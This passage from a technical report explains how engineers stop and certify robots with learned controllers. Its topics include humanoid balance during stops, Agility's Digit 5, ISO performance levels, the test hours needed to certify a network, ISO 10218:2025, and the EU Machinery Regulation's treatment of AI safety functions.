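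Stopping a robot can also create a hazard. At the bench, the gripper should keep hold of a part when the power goes off, because a dropped part could injure the hand below. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers define an approved way to end each action, then interrupt the robot at random points and compare what happens with the plan. Random interruptions are especially useful for testing a learned controller, because the robot may be in a posture that no engineer expected when the stop comes.

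### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A humanoid needs power to stay standing, so an emergency switch that cuts the power can make it fall, as Robotics & Automation News also notes. A 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has about 620 joules of potential energy, about 40 times the kinetic energy of a 30 kg arm moving at 1 m/s.

Agility Robotics first relied on a remote emergency stop for earlier versions of its humanoid robot Digit, then added a safety controller outside the robot. If communication with that controller failed, Digit fell over. Agility then moved the controller, a safety PLC, onto the robot and added a category 1 stop, which also works when communication is lost. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling. Automation World's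 *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, a measure of reliability. Even so, Agility kept these robots behind barriers.

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without barriers. According to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.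 The detection runs on an onboard NVIDIA computer, so Digit 5 is a commercial example of AI in a safety role.

Lowering the robot makes sense because a robot near the floor has little energy left to lose in a fall, but it takes time. If Digit 5 needed 0.1 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would cover about 3.4 m in that time. A robot 1.75 m tall could also fall on someone up to 1.75 m away, so it would have to detect the person from roughly 5 m. That is difficult at a blind corner, where the person may first appear much closer.

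An independent safety system can cut the power to a fixed arm without any help from the learned controller. A humanoid with a learned balance network has to keep its balance while it lowers itself to the ground, so the safety system must leave that network running until the robot is down. If the network fails or a leg motor breaks while the robot is lowering itself, it may still fall. Engineers therefore have to test the lowering motion from many postures, with and without a load.

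Agility says its robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safe Digit 5 is around people. Claims Journal considers legged humanoids less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

Agility's goal is "cooperative safety", which means working in the same space as people at a safe distance. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* distinguishes this from collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same piece at the same time. The bench in the running case is closer to collaborative safety, because the gripper has to reach where the worker's hands are. A robot that sits down whenever someone comes near couldn't deliver the parts, but an arm bolted beside the bench can stop near the worker without falling.

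## Showing that the robot is safe enough

An arm bolted beside the bench can have a simple, independent safety system, but someone still has to check that the system works. The assessor may be a colleague, a government inspector or a testing company such as TÜV Rheinland. Assessors typically ask for a risk assessment, proof that each safety function works, and an evaluation of the control system behind it, as TÜV Rheinland's services for robot makers and integrators show.

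The risk assessment covers the whole application. The engineer lists everyone who comes near the arm, including the people who clean it and clear jams, since most of the deaths in Layne's study happened during maintenance. For each task, the engineer records how the arm could hurt someone, how badly and how often, then chooses a protection and assesses the remaining risk. The engineer lists any protection that depends on the control system as a safety function. For the bench, these would include the emergency stop, the protective stop, the 0.13 m/s speed limit near the surface, and the limits on force, joint torque and reach. The assessor then needs evidence of how reliable each function is.

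### Performance levels

Engineers express this reliability as a performance level (PL), from a to e. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines each level by an average rate of dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. For example, a speed monitor fails dangerously if it no longer detects excessive speed, but safely if it stops the arm for no reason. Another standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose.

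| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None |
| b | 3 to 10 | SIL 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | SIL 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | SIL 2 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | SIL 3 |

The required performance level (PL) rises with the severity of the possible injury, the person's exposure and the difficulty of avoiding the danger. A crushed hand is a serious injury, and the worker at the bench is exposed all day. For this case, the decision chart in ISO 13849-1 gives PL d if the worker has a realistic chance of pulling the hand away, and PL e if not. The worker often has such a chance when the robot moves at 0.13 m/s, but hardly any at 1 m/s.

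Engineers show that a system meets PL d by calculating its failure rate from data on its parts, rather than by running it for a million hours. Suppose a speed monitor, with one sensor, one processor and one switch, fails dangerously once in 30 years on average. That is 1/(30 × 8,760) per hour, or 3.8 per million hours, which corresponds to PL b. With a second, independent monitor, both have to fail before the arm loses its protection. If the two check each other and catch every fault within a shift, unrelated failures almost never coincide, and the main danger is a shared cause such as a power surge. If 2% of failures disable both monitors at once, the rate falls to 0.02 × 3.8 = 0.08 per million hours, which is within PL e. Real checks miss some faults, so the true rate would be higher.

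This method doesn't work for a neural network's mistakes, because they don't come from worn or broken parts. A second copy of the network wouldn't help, since both copies would make the same mistake at the same moment. A second network with different training might avoid some of these mistakes, but both networks could still fail on the same badly lit image.

### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO (2025) treats an arm as partly completed machinery in Part 1 of its standard for industrial robots. ISO's companion document, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, covers the finished application, including the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment.

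This division explains why only an application can be collaborative. An arm's maker can build in force limiting, but doesn't know whether the arm will carry a small hot bolt or a large box of paper tissues (ISO's examples). In the running case, the maker also can't know that the parts have sharp edges or that a hand may lie flat under the gripper. Some of the protection may be outside the arm, as when a separate scanner detects people. ISO therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot". The US edition does the same and replaces "cobot" with "collaborative application", according to van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*.

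Part 2 also incorporates most of the contact rules in ISO/TS 15066. The method for calculating the protective separation distance is in a binding annex, but the contact limits and the procedure for validating them are only guidance.

Part 1 sorts robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, says a Class I robot has a maximum mass of 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s. All other robots are Class II. The class depends on the most the arm can physically do, not on what its safety functions allow. The arm in the running case is therefore Class II even if a monitor never lets it exceed 0.13 m/s, and so is a 3 kg desktop arm that can move at 1 m/s. ISO prescribes a test of the whole manipulator to determine the force.

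The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, but the new one requires more than 20 (Nelson Shea, 2025, *Warning! Explicit Content*). Nelson Shea handles compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots and led the committee's work on ISO/TS 15066. The new list includes limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which are particularly useful with a learned controller. An engineer can measure how far a programmed arm travels while braking on its taught path. A network may choose a posture in which the arm takes longer to stop, but a limit on stopping distance gives the engineer a fixed value for the separation formula.

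ISO also sets default performance levels (PLs). IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, lists PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop and for reduced speed, which is capped at 250 mm/s. The 0.13 m/s limit at the bench would presumably need PL d as well. An integrator may justify a different level with a fuller risk assessment, which requires more documentation.

Nelson Shea expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, and says that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close before then. A factory that buys an arm and assembles the application itself has to meet Part 2, although many such factories may not realise it. A factory that replaces its arm's program with a VLA would have to meet Part 2 as well.

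### Is a network a task program?

Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause devoted to machine learning, so the engineer has to fit a network into categories that ISO wrote for programs. In a draft of its robotics vocabulary, ISO (2025) defines a task program, which a person called the task programmer prepares, as a "set of instructions for motion and auxiliary functions" that specifies the robot's task. ISO distinguishes the task program from the control program, which determines the robot's basic capabilities and responses. Normally, only the manufacturer can change the control program after installation.

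A learned controller fits neither definition well. A prompt such as "put the part on the bench" specifies the task but contains no motions. The network's weights determine the motions, much as a control program does, but a factory can change the weights by fine-tuning the model on its own data. The draft's list of ways to program a robot does include using algorithms with sensor data, which could arguably cover training a network.

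The classification affects how much space an engineer must assume the robot will use. In the draft, a robot's operational space is the space it uses while performing all the motions its task program commands. An engineer can trace this space for a taught path but not for a network, and so must assume that the arm at the bench may use any part of the space within its monitored limits at any time.

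Because Part 2 counts the task program as part of the application, the risk assessment and the validation have to cover it. It probably makes the most sense to treat the network's weights, the prompt and the action-chunk settings together as the task program. The factory would give each combination a version number, lock it against casual changes, and reassess the application whenever the weights, prompt or settings change.

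### Three million hours without a failure

If a calculation from parts data can't establish how often a network makes a dangerous mistake, the remaining option is to run the robot and count. If dangerous failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). As in the earlier comparison of death rates, 95% confidence means that this chance must be only 5% for a robot at the limit, here one failure per million hours:

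e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20/λ = 3.0/0.000001 = 3 million hours

One robot would have to run day and night for 342 years. In a fleet of 500, each robot would have to run for 6,000 hours, which is 250 days of continuous operation or about three years of single shifts. One dangerous failure during the test raises the total from 3 million hours to 4.7 million, and two raise it to 6.3 million. Showing that the failure rate is low enough for PL e takes 30 million hours without a failure.

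Existing evidence falls far short of this. Agility reports 65,000 hours for its robots. Even if there had been no dangerous failures in that time and people had been nearby throughout, this would show only that the rate of dangerous failures is below 46 per million hours. A benchmark of 150 trials without a collision would show that the chance of a collision is below 2% per trial. At 360 picks an hour, that could still mean seven collisions an hour.

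The engineer also has to decide what to count. If the network sends the gripper down too fast on an empty patch of bench, nobody gets hurt and the error may go unnoticed, but the same motion could crush a hand an hour later. Engineers can find such errors sooner by putting a dummy hand under the gripper. Suppose that in normal use a hand lies there in 1% of picks. Three million hours would then include 10.8 million of these picks. With a dummy hand in place for every pick, 500 robots could complete the same number in 60 hours each, or 30,000 hours in total. This method assumes that the dummies look and move much like real hands, and it measures only the danger to hands under the gripper.

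Simulation can supply far more test hours, but those hours are evidence about the real robot only to the extent that the simulator reproduces real lighting, parts and people. Test hours from another factory have the same problem because conditions there may differ. For example, the workers may wear different gloves.

### Why designers certify the safety system instead

Retraining produces a different controller, so hours collected with the old network may no longer count. If a developer released a new version every month, the test would need about 4,100 robots running day and night to reach three million hours before the next release, and the result would apply to a network about to be replaced.

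The hours logged with the old network still provide some evidence about the safety of the new one. The two versions usually share most of their training data, and an engineer can run both on recorded images to see where their commands differ. But a network that is better on average can still be worse in one situation, such as when a worker wears grey gloves. There is no accepted formula for using the similarity of two networks to decide how many of the old hours should count.

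An independent speed monitor avoids most of this work. If the network commanded a speed above the limit near the bench once per year of continuous operation, that alone would cause 114 dangerous events per million hours without a monitor, more than the lowest performance level permits. With a PL d monitor, apart from a brief overshoot while the arm brakes, the arm can exceed the limit only after the monitor has failed, which happens less than once per million hours. This bound holds even if the network commands excessive speed every minute or the developer retrains the network every week. Designers therefore have a strong reason to certify the safety system and leave the network outside the certificate.

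The bound covers only what the monitor measures. A speed limit doesn't stop the network from opening the gripper too early and dropping a sharp part on someone's hand. The engineer could deal with that by changing the layout or using a gripper that can't open until the part is resting on the bench. If no such measure covers a danger, the network's own reliability still matters, and so do the three million hours.

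### Standards for balancing robots and for AI

Separating the network from the safety system is harder in a humanoid, because the robot may need a learned balance controller to lower itself safely. Existing standards also leave gaps. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the hazards of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply to factories. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO listed these gaps and noted that workplaces were already using such machines.

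The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, however many legs or wheels they have. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, and ISO doesn't appear to have published it by December. A committee draft normally still has to go to ISO's national members for another vote. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Germany and Europe. A second part, on integrating these robots into applications, is to follow.

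The draft excludes robots under full remote control and any robot outside an industrial workplace, such as the humanoids that kicked children at public shows.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including ones on testing, safety and ethics (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). China's market regulator has since approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026)).

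Guidance on AI in functional safety is further along. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), distinguishes three uses of AI, each of which could occur at the bench. AI can be part of a safety function, as when a learned hand detector sets the arm's speed limit. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as when a speed monitor checks an arm run by a VLA. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function, for example by having a language model draft the monitor's code.

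The report describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project listing, the requirements in Part 1 cover the same three uses, and engineers are meant to apply them alongside the existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, on 11 April 2026. Until the final version appears, an assessor judging a learned hand detector has guidance but no agreed test that the detector must pass.

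### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Older guides give the date as 14 January, which IBF Solutions lists among several dates the EU has corrected.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, the regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of high-risk machinery. Two of these categories concern safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one for separate safety components and one for machines with such systems built in.

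Whether a robot falls into either category depends on what its network is for. The arm at the bench probably falls into neither if a VLA only chooses its targets and conventional monitors enforce the limits. But a learned hand detector that decides when the arm may exceed 0.13 m/s performs a safety function and is much more likely to need outside assessment. Designers therefore also have a legal reason to keep networks out of the safety system.

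It is less clear whether "self-evolving" describes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* applies the term to AI-based machine-safety systems in general. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning while in use. A manufacturer would be wise to plan for the broader reading, because an outside assessment takes time to arrange.

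The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must write these requirements, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should then, in principle, need one conformity assessment instead of two. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* stresses that the January 2027 date has not moved.

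The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for up to 18 months without its detailed AI requirements, although the general duty to build a safe machine applies throughout. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology. Manufacturers may also rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act where these cover the relevant requirements.

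The Omnibus also redefines "safety component" under the AI Act. The term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks and components whose failure endangers people. A VLA that moves a 30 kg arm could fall into the second group, even though the law's preamble says that AI intended solely for automation doesn't perform a safety function. Manufacturers will need guidance from the Commission on this point.

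### Slow rules and fast deployment

ISO took nearly eight years to revise ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). In the same article, Nelson Shea and Carole Franklin, director of standards at the US trade association A3, argue that standards have to keep pace with the technology. Novanta, which supplies the robotics industry, makes the same case for humanoids in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026). Sárosi also found that the main safety standards lag behind the technology.

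The slow process of writing standards has some benefits. Nelson Shea describes a group of 160 members from most of the large manufacturing countries, and argues that explicit requirements let buyers compare manufacturers on equal terms. A rule written in 2023 for the learned controllers of that year might already be out of date. The delay matters less for a fixed arm, because the existing standard allows an engineer to put conventional limits around any controller. Makers of humanoids are more affected because they have no finished international standard for a robot that can fall on someone.

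Others think deployment is moving too fast. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to work without fences within 18 months and considers the safety standards far from ready. He cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who argues that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles the rare, confusing situations that determine whether it is safe. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind developers of self-driving cars in collecting failures and learning from them. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it would profit if robot makers followed his advice, but his point about demonstrations is consistent with the arithmetic of test hours.

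Cass wants companies to prove that their robots keep learning from every failure. That would probably make the robots safer over time, but each round of learning produces a new network, and the hours of testing done on the old one may no longer count. A company can keep retraining the network and still accumulate test hours only if the protection that people rely on stays the same.
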